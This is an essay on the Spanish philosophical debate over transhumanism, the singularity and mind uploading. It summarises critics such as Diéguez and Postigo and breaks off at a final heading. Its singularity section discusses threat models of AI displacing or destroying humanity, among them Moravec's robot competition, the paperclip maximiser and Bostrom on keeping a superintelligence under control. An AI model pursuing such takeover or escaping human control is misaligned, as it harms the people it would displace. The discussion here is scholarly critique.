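# The Spanish philosophical debate on transhumanism and the singularity

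## What transhumanism claims and who debates it in Spain

Transhumanism is a movement whose members want people to use technology to overcome human biological limits: ageing, disease, the ceiling on intelligence and, in the boldest versions, death. They look forward to posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities far beyond ours. Spanish philosophers have argued about these ideas since at least 2001, and the best-known of them are critics. The two main figures are Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga, and Elena Postigo, a bioethicist at the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Madrid. They give some of the same warnings but argue from incompatible premises. Postigo judges the new technologies by an account of human nature, the traits that supposedly belong to every human being, while Diéguez thinks no such account can settle what we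 may change about ourselves.

### The transhumanist case

The term "transhumanism" is older than the movement. In *Transhumanismo y singularidad tecnológica*, the lawyer and urban planner Albert Cortina Ramos traces it to the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, who had favoured eugenics for a time. Horrified by what others had done in the name of eugenics, Huxley proposed the term in 1957 for the view that human beings should improve themselves through science and technology, whether by genetic means or by changing their surroundings and society, while remaining human.

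The programme that Spanish authors discuss dates from 1990, when the philosopher Max More published "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy". In *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafío posthumano*, Diéguez uses More's definition of transhumanism as a set of philosophies for guiding us towards a posthuman condition. According to More, these philosophies share humanism's respect for reason and science, its commitment to progress, and its attachment to this life rather than a supernatural one after death. They differ from humanism in anticipating radical changes in our nature and in the lives open to us. More expects these changes to come from neuroscience and drugs, research on life extension, nanotechnology, artificial "ultraintelligence" and the exploration of space.

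This definition combines a goal and a forecast. Someone could want the posthuman condition but doubt that any of these sciences will produce it, or expect the change and dread it. Separating the goal from the forecast makes the Spanish debate easier to follow, because Diéguez spends much of his effort on the forecasts and Postigo spends most of hers on the goal.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, added that we have a moral duty to improve the physical and cognitive capacities of the species. In the definition that Cortina Ramos quotes, this duty includes ridding the human condition of what is unwanted and unnecessary, including mortality. The argument starts from the humanist view that people should use reason to better their condition through education and culture. Transhumanists add that the species in its present form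 is at an early stage of its development. If technology applied to the organism can remove suffering and ageing, they argue, it seems arbitrary to improve people through education but not by changing their bodies.

A critic can deny that altering the organism continues the work of educating it, or grant this and deny that a permission to improve ever becomes a duty. Diéguez, who holds that human beings have built themselves through technology from the start, has to rely on the second objection. Cortina Ramos makes neither objection and instead asks what the improvement is for. His position, which he calls "advanced humanism," is that we should perfect the human project as a whole, and that this project is open to the transcendent.

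Diéguez has also tried to set out what a transhumanist must assume, and *Transhumanismo tecnocientífico, ¿un nuevo metarrelato?* (Moreno Sarmiento, 2023) reproduces his list of thirteen assumptions. Some are metaphysical, for instance that life and mind are fundamentally information, or that a person's worth does not depend on the material that carries it. Some concern values, such as a principle of "morphological freedom". Others are predictions that whatever is technically feasible will be done and that our control over the risks will keep improving. Diéguez is a critic of transhumanism, and few transhumanists need all thirteen assumptions. For example, people who hope to live on in a computer have to assume that the mind is information, but wanting a drug for better memory doesn't require that.

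### Machines, genes and the other posthumanism

Cascales Tornel (2019), who teaches at the University of Navarra and reviewed Diéguez's first book on transhumanism, describes how Diéguez classifies the field. Diéguez divides what he calls techno-scientific transhumanism into a cybernetic branch and a biological one, though a person can support both. People in the cybernetic branch expect a superintelligence, an artificial system that surpasses human beings in nearly all intellectual tasks. They hope to keep up with it by merging with machines or by mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a machine. People in the biological branch put their hopes in drugs and gene editing, including edits that pass to descendants.

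The term "posthuman species" has different senses in different branches of transhumanism. In an interview with Catalán (2025), *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, Diéguez explained that safe gene editing could one day produce people so genetically different from us that they could have children only with one another. They would be a new species in the biological sense. Advocates of merging with machines call the resulting hybrid a new species because of what it could do, whatever its ancestry.

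He also considers some branches more realistic than others. He takes research on slowing ageing seriously because it has already succeeded in mice, and he expects devices that link brains to computers to spread. He thinks uploading is science fiction and will remain so.

Cultural posthumanism has a similar name to transhumanism but is a different project. García-Arnaldos (2021), in *Antiexcepcionalismo humano y el problema de la identidad*, counts Donna Haraway, N. Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti among its "critical" authors. They question the idea of the human as an autonomous, rational subject at the centre of things, above animals and separate from machines. They do not promise longer lives or better memories. Transhumanists also think the posthuman is still to come, while others in the debate hold that we already live in a posthuman world.

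Writers use the labels inconsistently. García-Arnaldos treats transhumanism as the branch of posthumanism that insists on technological progress, whereas Diéguez lists the cultural current as a variety of transhumanism. The Spanish debate is almost entirely about the techno-scientific kind, which is what "transhumanism" means from here on.

### The debate since 2001

Diéguez (2001), in *Milenarismo tecnológico* ("Technological Millenarianism"), criticized two American researchers, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. Both predicted that intelligent robots would inherit the Earth as our "mental children" and recommended moving human minds into machines. Diéguez granted for the sake of argument that such machines would come, but argued that the forecasts were still badly founded. Minsky had proposed to solve the overpopulation of an immortal world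 by making people smaller or sending them into space. Diéguez drily remarks that, to keep things academic, he will call these ideas too audacious. He also complained that there was no "technoethics" comparable to bioethics. According to Moreno Sarmiento, he was still making much the same complaint about the ethics of AI twenty years later.

The subject reached a wider Spanish public in 2015, when Albert Cortina and the biologist Miquel-Àngel Serra published the collection *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* ("Humans or Posthumans?"). Cortina drew on widely different views. In a talk that year he quoted Jaime de Cendra, a Catholic priest who holds that only love achieves transcendence, and Jordi Serra del Pino, a futurist who suggests that computer viruses may already be the first posthuman life.

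Then came the book that reviewers in several countries would pick up. Diéguez (2017), in *Transhumanismo*, moves through five chapters:

1. He describes the movement and its origins, and explains its appeal partly by its likeness to the traditional religions and partly by its ties to science.
2. He turns to superintelligent machines, cyborgs and the singularity, the predicted moment when machines improve themselves so fast that humans no longer steer events. A section called "A Chat with My Immortal Copies" deals with uploading.
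3. He weighs biomedical enhancement, meaning interventions that improve a normal human capacity or add a new one. He thinks its defenders argue well and deserve detailed answers. Objections from a natural order do not impress him, and he concentrates on the effects on society.
4. He brings in José Ortega y Gasset, the Spanish philosopher who held that each person must invent a life project, which technology serves. The chapter's title is "You Have to Know What to Desire".
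5. He tries to cool the promises, and describes a "business of promises" in which researchers compete for money by announcing marvels.

He concludes that enhancement will be desirable in some cases, perhaps many, and that sensible regulation will work better than the ban the harshest critics demand. He mostly sets aside the people who want to breed a successor species, whom he calls *antropófugos* (those who flee from the human), a word he borrows from Jorge Riechmann.

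Postigo's main articles came soon after. In *Bioethics and Transhumanism from the Perspective of Human Nature*, Postigo Solana (2019) traces how the concept of human nature has changed through history, then judges the proposed interventions. After writing on the subject again in 2021, she defended a "third way" in *Naturaleza humana y transhumanismo* (2022), between those who reduce human nature to biology and those who dissolve it into society and culture. She lists intelligence, a social and historical life, freedom, dignity, finitude and vulnerability among the traits humans share. She and Diéguez both lectured in a 2021 summer course on "the transhuman future of humanity" at Madrid's Complutense University.

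That year Diéguez published *Cuerpos inadecuados* ("Inadequate Bodies"), whose title describes how transhumanists see the body. *Reseña de Cuerpos inadecuados* (Quer, 2022) reviews it chapter by chapter. Diéguez opens with the Chinese scientist who altered the genes of two girls to protect them from HIV. He points out that scientists were outraged about safety and did not regard such experiments as immoral in themselves. Chapters on immortality, human nature and dignity follow, and the last one turns to animals. There Diéguez worries about what he calls the Galatea syndrome, after the statue that its sculptor fell in love with. We might make animals so magnificent that people would want some biological or psychological bond with them, and would use animals even more freely for human ends. This is the reverse of the usual fear of a Frankenstein, an engineered creature that repels us.

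In *Pensar la tecnología* (2024), Diéguez widened the subject to technology in general. By the time of the interview with Catalán, he wanted neither a free market in modifications nor a total ban, and he praised the European Union's AI law as a model. In *¿Transformará la IA en el futuro la mente humana?* (August 2026), he discussed how AI affects minds that remain in biological brains, drawing on a mathematical model by Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues about AI and the "collapse" of knowledge.

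### Other critics

Alfredo Marcos, a philosopher at the University of Valladolid, challenges transhumanism's foundations. In *Caverna 2.0*, Marcos and Pérez Marcos (2019) call it an intellectual fashion and trace it to dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate things. Carlos Beorlegui, of the University of Deusto in Bilbao, approaches the subject through philosophical anthropology, the study of what kind of being a human is. Adela Cortina (not to be confused with Albert Cortina), an ethicist at the University of Valencia, writes on the ethics of AI and of interventions in the brain. Jesús Zamora Bonilla, a philosopher of science at the UNED, Spain's distance university, is impatient with prophets of every kind and criticizes posthumanism, among other targets, in *Contra apocalípticos* (2021).

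In an interview with Filosofía & co., *Francesc Torralba* (2026), the theologian and philosopher Francesc Torralba, who won the Ratzinger Prize in 2023, says that technologists have become "the new messiahs". He worries that people hand their freedom to a machine that feels no guilt and never has to bear the consequences of its decisions. Diéguez had made a religious comparison in 2001, so believers and non-believers share at least this criticism. The comparison is better at explaining the movement's appeal than at refuting its claims, since a promise can resemble a religious one and still come true.

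Transhumanism continues to draw new critics in Spain. In *La patologización de la condición humana* (2026), Rodríguez Comellas, a secondary-school philosophy teacher in Cáceres, argued that transhumanists have replaced the classical idea of human nature with a view of the human being as a set of deficits to be repaired.

### The advocates

José Luis Cordeiro, an engineer of Venezuelan origin, is the most visible defender of transhumanism in Spain. He popularises the ideas of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects the singularity around 2045. He explained them to the journalist Iñaki Gabilondo on the television channel #0 on 17 March 2016. Diéguez recommends the interview as an example of the somewhat naive enthusiasm of Kurzweil's followers.

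Cordeiro made the case at book length in *La muerte de la muerte* ("The Death of Death", 2018), which he wrote with the British futurist David Wood. They argue that ageing is not biologically inevitable, since some cells and some simple organisms show no signs of it. They see ageing as damage that medicine can learn to repair, and therefore think doctors should treat it as a disease. Because technology advances at an accelerating rate, they argue, the cure could come within decades, in time for many people now alive. Their moral argument is that a society that could defeat ageing ought to try, because ageing is behind most deaths in the world and life is the first of human rights.

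The argument depends mostly on the premise about acceleration. Without it, the biology shows only that a cure is conceivable. Diéguez himself accepts that a much longer life is possible, and says that many scientists admit people might reach 150 or more. The best Spanish result he cites, according to Quer, comes from María Blasco's team, which lengthened mice's telomeres (the protective ends of chromosomes) and extended their lives by thirteen per cent, a real gain but still very far from eliminating death.

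Some philosophers defend enhancement more quietly. Francisco Lara, who teaches moral philosophy at the University of Granada, edited *Más que humanos* ("More than Human", 2021) with Julian Savulescu, the Australian philosopher who became known at Oxford for defending enhancement. Their argument is a liberal one about what people may choose for themselves and their children, and it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's dates or on immortality. Savulescu came to Madrid in May 2019 for an international congress on transhumanism at the Comillas Pontifical University, where the critics had the chance to argue with him in person.

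### Readers in Latin America

Diéguez's books are also read in Latin America. Journals in Spain, Argentina and Mexico reviewed the 2017 book, though the reviewer for the Mexican journal, *Tópicos*, was Cascales Tornel, who works in Spain. Quer, who teaches at the Universidad de los Andes in Chile, reviewed *Cuerpos inadecuados* for another Mexican journal, and Moreno Sarmiento reviewed it in Colombia. Moreno Sarmiento states that the 2017 book has had great influence on Spanish-speaking readers, but gives no figures to support this.

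Reviews are weak evidence of influence because they are among the easiest things for a journal to publish, and they cannot show whether the books changed anyone's mind or whether a legislator or ethics committee noticed them. They do show that academics in several countries thought the books worth explaining to their colleagues.

The sample is also skewed, since Cascales Tornel and Quer both work at Catholic-inspired universities and both have reservations about how Diéguez treats human nature. Cascales Tornel thinks Diéguez drops the appeal to human nature too soon and so loses a firm basis for opposing unlimited transhumanist wishes. Quer finds Diéguez's account of human nature incomplete because it covers little beyond rationality and genetics. Readers with other commitments might instead have asked Diéguez why he wants limits at all.

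Latin American philosophers also write about transhumanism, which is evidence of a debate there but not of Diéguez's influence on it. In Bogotá, Muñoz González's *Transhumanismo* starts from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's view that modern technology turns everything into exploitable resources, and argues that transhumanism now extends this treatment to human beings. Terrones's *Una aproximación general al transhumanismo y su problematización* (2019), from a research project at the Pontifical Catholic University of Ecuador, instead considers the societies the technologies would enter, which already have deep economic inequality and racial discrimination.

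## The singularity and artificial superintelligence

Discussions of the singularity conflate three claims: that people can build a superintelligence, that they will do so soon, and that it will displace humanity. The first could be true even if the other two are false. Diéguez's 2001 article deals mainly with the third.

### Would intelligent robots drive us out?

Moravec had written in the mid-1980s that intelligent machines would be "alternative inhabitants" of our ecological niche, and would threaten our existence even if they meant us well. Diéguez took the ecology literally and asked what would have to be true for robots to drive humans extinct. He found at least three conditions:

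1. Robots must be able to preserve and reproduce themselves, and must want to. It isn't obvious that a machine, however intelligent, would develop that desire on its own.
2. They must be able to live without us, which means finding their own energy and setting their own goals. Diéguez thinks this takes some self-awareness, which they might never have.
3. They must need largely the same resources as we do, and get them in much the same way.

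Moravec took the first two for granted and never discussed the third. Even if all three hold, extinction is only one possible result. Most of the competing species that ecologists can observe coexist, usually because each settles for a narrower niche. To show what extinction would take, Diéguez turned to the Lotka-Volterra model, the textbook description of two species in competition. In its usual form:

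dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁)/K₂

Humans are species 1 and robots are species 2. N is the size of a population and r is its growth rate. K is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the environment would support if the other species were absent. The coefficient a₁₂ measures how much of the humans' carrying capacity one robot takes up, and a₂₁ measures how much of the robots' carrying capacity one human takes up. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two robots use as much of what people need as one extra person would.

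The model has four possible outcomes: humans win, robots win, both survive, or the winner depends on the starting populations. Robots exclude humans only if a₁₂ > K₁/K₂ and a₂₁ < K₂/K₁. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Earth could support 10 billion humans, a₁₂ is 0.5 and a₂₁ is 0.3. The outcome then depends on how many robots the Earth could support.

| Carrying capacity for robots (K₂) | Humans in the end | Robots in the end |
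| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 billion | 8.8 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 10 billion | 5.9 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 15 billion | 2.9 billion | 14.1 billion |
| 50 billion | 0 | 50 billion |

In the first row K₁/K₂ is 2, well above 0.5, so the robots cannot exclude us. In the last row it is 0.2, so they do. The outcome changes at a capacity of 20 billion robots. Each robot competes no harder in the last row than in the first, but there is room for more of them.

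Diéguez concluded that nobody can know these values, so all four outcomes remain open. This is enough to answer Moravec, who had presented one of them as our probable fate, but it does not rule out the other three. Diéguez also remarked that the speed at which robots multiply has no effect on the result. This is slightly too strong, because when the starting numbers decide the winner, faster growth can let a population win from a start that would otherwise have lost.

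A bigger difficulty is that the model treats the carrying capacities (K) and the coefficients as constants. That is a fair approximation for two species of beetle in a jar of flour, but intelligent robots could raise their own carrying capacity by building power stations and factories, and if they built on farmland they would lower ours. With the figures above, each extra billion of capacity for robots reduces the human population by about 590 million, until none are left. Robert Jastrow, an American astronomer whom Diéguez also discusses, expected computers and people to live in symbiosis until the computers became so intelligent that they had no more use for us. In the model, a helpful partner has a negative coefficient, which would have to become positive when the symbiosis ended, and a constant cannot describe that change.

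People can change the constants too. As long as humans build the machines, humans decide how many there are, which fits Diéguez's own view that societies can control technology. He pointed out that lines of development often fail because public opinion is against them.

His other argument was that far superior robots would not want our niche. Moravec had imagined machines 10³⁰ times as intelligent as we are. Diéguez reasoned that the more two kinds of creature differ, the less their needs overlap. Oxygen and water vapour corrode machinery, and the atmosphere blocks much of the sun's energy, so the robots would probably leave us here, like the mice in a barn whose farmer has moved to the city. Moravec had also considered that the robots might leave, and thought it provincial to want to stay on Earth.

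This is the weakest part of the article, because different needs protect us only if the robots can meet theirs without damaging what we live on. A farmer who drains a marsh destroys the frogs' habitat even though he doesn't compete with them for food. Existing AI systems also use the same electricity and water supplies as everyone else.

### Kurzweil's dates

In 2016 Diéguez criticized the claim that superintelligence is near, focusing mainly on Kurzweil. Kurzweil had predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that people talking with it could not tell it from a human. The singularity would follow around 2045, when machines would control the Earth's energy and materials and begin to spread through the cosmos. Kurzweil looks forward to this because he expects us to merge with the machines or upload our minds to them.

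Kurzweil bases much of his confidence on Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Diéguez objects that it is not a law, because no physical cause keeps the doubling going. Moore offered it as an aspiration for the industry, and he thought the singularity would never happen. All known exponential growth eventually levels off. In February 2016, *Nature* reported that chip makers were about to acknowledge that the doubling was nearing its end.

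Kurzweil admits that each technology eventually reaches its limits, but replies that another then takes over, so computing as a whole keeps accelerating. Diéguez answers that this succession must also end at some point, and that the important question is whether it ends before or after machines are able to take control. Kurzweil is sure that it will be after, but Diéguez finds no argument for this beyond Kurzweil's trust in his own generalisation.

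Diéguez also denied that more computing power amounts to more intelligence. Some of the problems that an intelligent being faces may not be computable. The successes of the time, such as the Go program AlphaGo and IBM's quiz champion Watson, were useless outside their specialities. Nobody had built a machine with general, versatile intelligence, he wrote, and nobody foresaw one by any definite date. He cited a 2006 article in which twenty-five AI researchers discussed the next twenty-five years of their field. None mentioned a general superintelligence, and nearly all of the few who mentioned robots with human intelligence said they were a long way off. He considered deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, to be old mathematics with faster computers and more data rather than a great theoretical leap.

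### The record of 2025 and 2026

The Turing test was the first milestone that AI reached. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, describes an experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a human and a program side by side and then said which was which. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time. A five-minute test is lenient, but the result came four years before the date Kurzweil had predicted.

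METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this task length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

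OpenAI announced in October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published on the website LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open mathematical problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results; the previous record for a whole year was four.

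Diéguez's description of AI was accurate in 2016 but no longer is, because a single model can now hold a conversation, write software and work on a theorem. The ingredients he thought unimpressive have produced far more capable systems than he expected. Two of his suggestions from 2001 have also aged badly: that the market would favour specialised machines because they are more profitable, and that creative work might stay with humans while robots did the repetitive jobs.

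His criticism of Moore's law is as good as ever, but it matters less than he or Kurzweil supposed, because better training methods and far more money have advanced AI along with faster chips. His point about exponential growth also applies to METR's trend. If the doubling continued for five more years, 27 hours would become nearly three million, or more than three centuries of nonstop work. The trend may well level off before then, but no one can tell from the curve where.

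The singularity also requires machines that speed up their own improvement, and there is some early evidence for Kurzweil on this point. In a separate assessment that month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. That is still a long way from machines that control the planet's resources. Diéguez had doubted that machines would ever become sophisticated enough to acquire the will to replace us, and their results on long software tasks and proofs don't settle whether he was right.

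### Can a machine be intelligent at all?

Diéguez never claimed that superintelligence is impossible. In 2016 he accepted that no argument had shown it to be, but added that something possible may still be too difficult for us ever to build. He quoted the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had written that true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible, since we had no idea how to begin building it. Ten years later, it is hard to maintain that we have no idea how to begin.

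In *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?*, a 2026 lecture to Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, Adela Cortina grants that language models easily pass the Turing test. But she argues that AI is not intelligent, because intelligence requires a biological body with which to be situated in the world, understand it from a cultural background and take a stance towards it. Following Floridi, she calls AI a form of agency without intelligence. A program can act without human intervention, and can even modify its initial programming, but it understands nothing and is not responsible for what it does. She thinks the difference shows in dialogue, where a real partner must be able to speak in the first person, as a participant rather than an observer. For Cortina, intelligence is more about deciding which problems are worth solving than about solving them, and for now only humans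 have general intelligence.

This is a good argument about responsibility. If a car or a weapon cannot answer for what it does, the people who build and use it must. It is a weaker argument against superintelligence, because superintelligence is a matter of performance. A system could outdo us without a body or any understanding, just as a computer-checked proof is valid whether or not its author understood it. Agency without intelligence, in Cortina's sense, might also be enough to harm us.

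In *Inteligencia artificial, superinteligencia y mejora cognitiva*, the Colombian philosopher Duarte Arias (2026) reviews the older philosophical objections. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book, and concluded that manipulating symbols is not understanding. Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that intelligent behaviour depends on context and on dealing with the world, neither of which programmers can reduce to formal rules.

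Roger Penrose's argument uses Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Suppose one such system, F, captured all the methods of human mathematicians. A mathematician who assumed this could see that a certain statement was true although F could not prove it, so F cannot capture all her methods. A common reply is that she could see this only if she knew F was consistent, and nobody has shown that human mathematicians know their own methods are consistent.

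Duarte Arias infers that task-specific AI is feasible but general AI is not. The proofs of 2026 undermine the use of Searle's and Penrose's arguments to predict what machines will be able to do. They don't refute Searle, whose subject was understanding, and they don't strictly refute Penrose either, because the theorems that machines have proved can be proved with ordinary mathematics. Duarte Arias himself limits the Gödel argument to AI built on symbolic rules, and today's models are not built that way.

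Kurzweil hopes for both a superior machine and superior human beings who have merged with it, but Duarte Arias denies that AI brings the second. He divides cognitive improvements into three kinds. Some restore a lost or weakened ability, as when the program Sincrolab adapts games for patients with attention deficit disorder. Others raise ability within the human range, as when a chess player trains against the program AlphaZero. The third kind, superhuman improvement, would have to transform what human experience is like, and he argues that faster information processing doesn't do that. This argument concerns only human improvement, so it doesn't rule out machines overtaking humans.

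Beorlegui Rodríguez (2015), in *El post-humanismo robótico de Ray Kurzweil*, focuses on the obligations Kurzweil thinks we would have to intelligent machines. Kurzweil expects robots to have consciousness, freedom and feelings, so he thinks people would have to recognise them as persons and would need a "cyberethics" to govern relations between humans and robots and among robots. Beorlegui examines the conception of the human being behind this "extended humanism" and finds it interesting but problematic. Kurzweil's optimism depends largely on his view that future machines will be human although not biological, so their civilisation would count as ours. If Cortina is right that machines cannot be subjects, that future would contain no persons once we were gone.

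### Diéguez changes his emphasis

In 2001 Diéguez thought superior machines were unlikely to become our rivals because they would have little interest in what we need. In 2016 he thought that lack of interest could be fatal, and used the stock example of a machine built to make as many paper clips as possible, whatever the consequences, which would destroy us through indifference. Such a machine needs no wish to reproduce and no niche like ours, so the three conditions of 2001 give no protection against it. He recommended restricting AI to particular tasks and permanently abandoning general AI.

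Diéguez was also fairly respectful of Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) examines ways of keeping a superintelligence under control. Diéguez had the bleak impression that none of them would work, and he thought we could not expect something with such a different body, history and social life to develop ethics like ours. He faulted Bostrom mainly for being so sure that superintelligence would arrive soon and suddenly.

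By February 2026 the tone had changed. In *El apocalipsis*, an essay for the magazine *Letras Libres*, Diéguez gives "very little" value to both apocalyptic and wildly optimistic visions of AI. He considers nuclear war and runaway climate change more probable than an AI apocalypse, and asks whether an AI that understands the world as well as we do is feasible.

He can consistently think that a superintelligence would be dangerous and that nobody is likely to build one. But his advice to abandon general AI only makes sense if the chance of someone building one is worth worrying about. In the 2026 essay he mocks the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at one in ten, and those who say that even a much smaller risk would deserve attention because so much is at stake. His own argument in 2016 was much like theirs. He said researchers should give up general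 AI because it was the most threatening of the field's projects, even though it was also the most uncertain. The project has since become much less uncertain, which should make that advice more pressing.

### Who gains from the forecasts?

The 2026 essay builds on a political argument that Diéguez had been developing for years. Diéguez (2020) argues in *La función ideológica del transhumanismo y algunos de sus presupuestos* that transhumanism works as an ideology by presenting certain ends as desirable and so legitimising the technologies that supposedly lead to them. He adopts the French sociologist Bruno Latour's charge that since the 1980s the elites have stopped trying to lead the world and have looked for a way out of it. Diéguez says transhumanists tell everyone else that they too can escape, whether to Mars or to life in a computer, but he sees the movement as an escape for only a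 few and a smokescreen for everyone else.

Millenarianism, the belief that history will soon end and a new, perfect age will follow, helps to justify what would be lost. In 2001 Diéguez used it to explain why Moravec could describe the end of his own species so cheerfully, since people who are preparing a perfect age can excuse almost any sacrifice. In 2020 he described a secular version in which humanity is the chrysalis that the butterfly leaves behind, and punned that the *redención* (redemption) transhumanists offer is really *rendición* (surrender). The other justification is technological determinism, the belief that people will end up doing whatever is technically possible. If that were true, regulation would be pointless. Diéguez thinks it is false and sees the real problem as governance, because private companies now develop much of this technology beyond public control.

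In *Letras Libres*, Diéguez applies this to AI. Technology magnates say that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy us and a friendly one would save us. They also say that only they know how to build the friendly one, so governments must leave them alone. Diéguez suspects this is a marketing strategy. He asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether the executives were sincere, and it replied that many may be truly terrified but that the rhetoric is also a powerful marketing tool. He liked the answer, but a chatbot's reply is weak evidence of what executives think.

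Marketing cannot explain all the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it, according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Diéguez mentions, have a book to sell but no AI model, and Yudkowsky wants the big AI laboratories shut down. A claim can also be right even if the people making it stand to profit. Diéguez accepted this about ageing in 2020. Drug companies would profit enormously if regulators classed ageing as a disease, but he thinks there are good philosophical reasons for doing so.

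On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This doesn't fit the picture of magnates who reject every restriction, but an agreement among companies would leave the decision with the people from whom Diéguez wants to take it. The companies also do not yet agree on how to measure the limits. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, is easy to game.

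Diéguez concludes that the public must "contain Silicon Valley" whether or not its executives' forecasts are marketing. If the executives exaggerate, their forecasts should not steer public policy, and if they are right, the matter is too dangerous to leave to them. He adds that technology should serve ends that people have thought about and, following Ortega, complains that people have largely stopped thinking about what those ends should be.

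People could also lose control to machines that are convenient but no more intelligent than they are. In 2001 Diéguez warned that the talk of extinction distracted from nearer dangers, such as dependence on machines for important social decisions and the way responsibility dissolves in a technological system. The October 2026 interview with Torralba in Filosofía & co. considers the same kind of loss in everyday life. It starts with choices that people already leave to an algorithm, such as the route to work or Saturday's restaurant, and goes on to whom we hire and whom we love.

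## Mind uploading and personal identity

Moravec and Kurzweil proposed that people could keep up with superior machines by uploading their minds into them. In *El volcado de la mente en la máquina*, Diéguez (2022) uses the philosopher Mark Walker's list of what anyone who hopes for this must believe: that computers can think and be conscious, that someone could capture all the information that makes a particular mind what it is, and that the person would survive the transfer.

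Brain emulation is a more modest aim than mind uploading, since a team could emulate a brain perfectly without uploading anyone. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a brain at some chosen level of detail. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) contrast it with a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. Diéguez points out that an upload would also have to be conscious and be the same person as before.

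Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three ways of doing it:

- **Destructive uploading.** Technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model.
- **Gradual uploading.** Tiny devices each attach themselves to a neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place, then move on to others until no neurons are left.
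- **Non-destructive uploading.** A scanner records the living brain in enough detail to copy it and leaves it intact. No such scanner is in prospect.

### How far brain emulation has come

The human brain has 86 billion neurons, connected by about 150 trillion synapses that keep changing. It has nearly as many glial cells as neurons, and the neurons could not work without them. Diéguez compared these figures with those for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and remarked in 2022 that nobody had fully simulated even the worm.

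That was still true in 2025. Researchers had mapped the worm's wiring about ten times, and models of its nervous system and body reproduced some of its behaviour. But a wiring diagram does not show how each neuron behaves. That requires recordings from living animals, which Zanichelli and colleagues found covered only about half of the worm's neurons. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond.

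Research on the fruit fly has advanced faster. Researchers have complete wiring maps of its brain, and models based on them have correctly predicted how neurons respond in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. It had connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly a work in progress.

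Two weeks later the biologist Bing Wen Brunton answered with a "digital sphinx", described in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Her team trained a network based on the worm's wiring to drive a fly's body. If such a network can do that, lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works the way a fly's brain does.

Mapping a mammal's whole brain is still far off. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. A scan of an entire human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless think that mapping a mammal's brain is possible in principle, because researchers can study dead tissue for as long as they need. Recording every neuron in a living brain runs into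 physical limits. The technology is therefore moving towards destructive uploading, which is harder to defend as survival than gradual uploading.

Jesús Zamora Bonilla, whom Diéguez quotes with approval, argued in 2019 that no possible technology could build a synapse-by-synapse replica of a scanned brain. This may be true of a physical replica, but an emulation is software. His better objection is that an animal's mental capacities depend on its body and on the surroundings in which it evolved, so a copied mind would work like the original only if someone also rebuilt what Ortega called its "circumstance". In *¿Es realmente accesorio el cuerpo?*, Ostiz Blanco (2020) asks whether a computer could know how to ride a bicycle without nerves, muscles and bones.

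A map of the fly's whole nervous system, published in June 2026, gives Zamora Bonilla some support. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, local circuits distributed through the nervous system coordinate the fly's behaviour, which challenges the idea of a central controller. Engineers can simulate a body too, as Eon did, so his objection means that uploading is a much larger task, but it doesn't show that uploading is impossible.

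### Would the machine have a mind?

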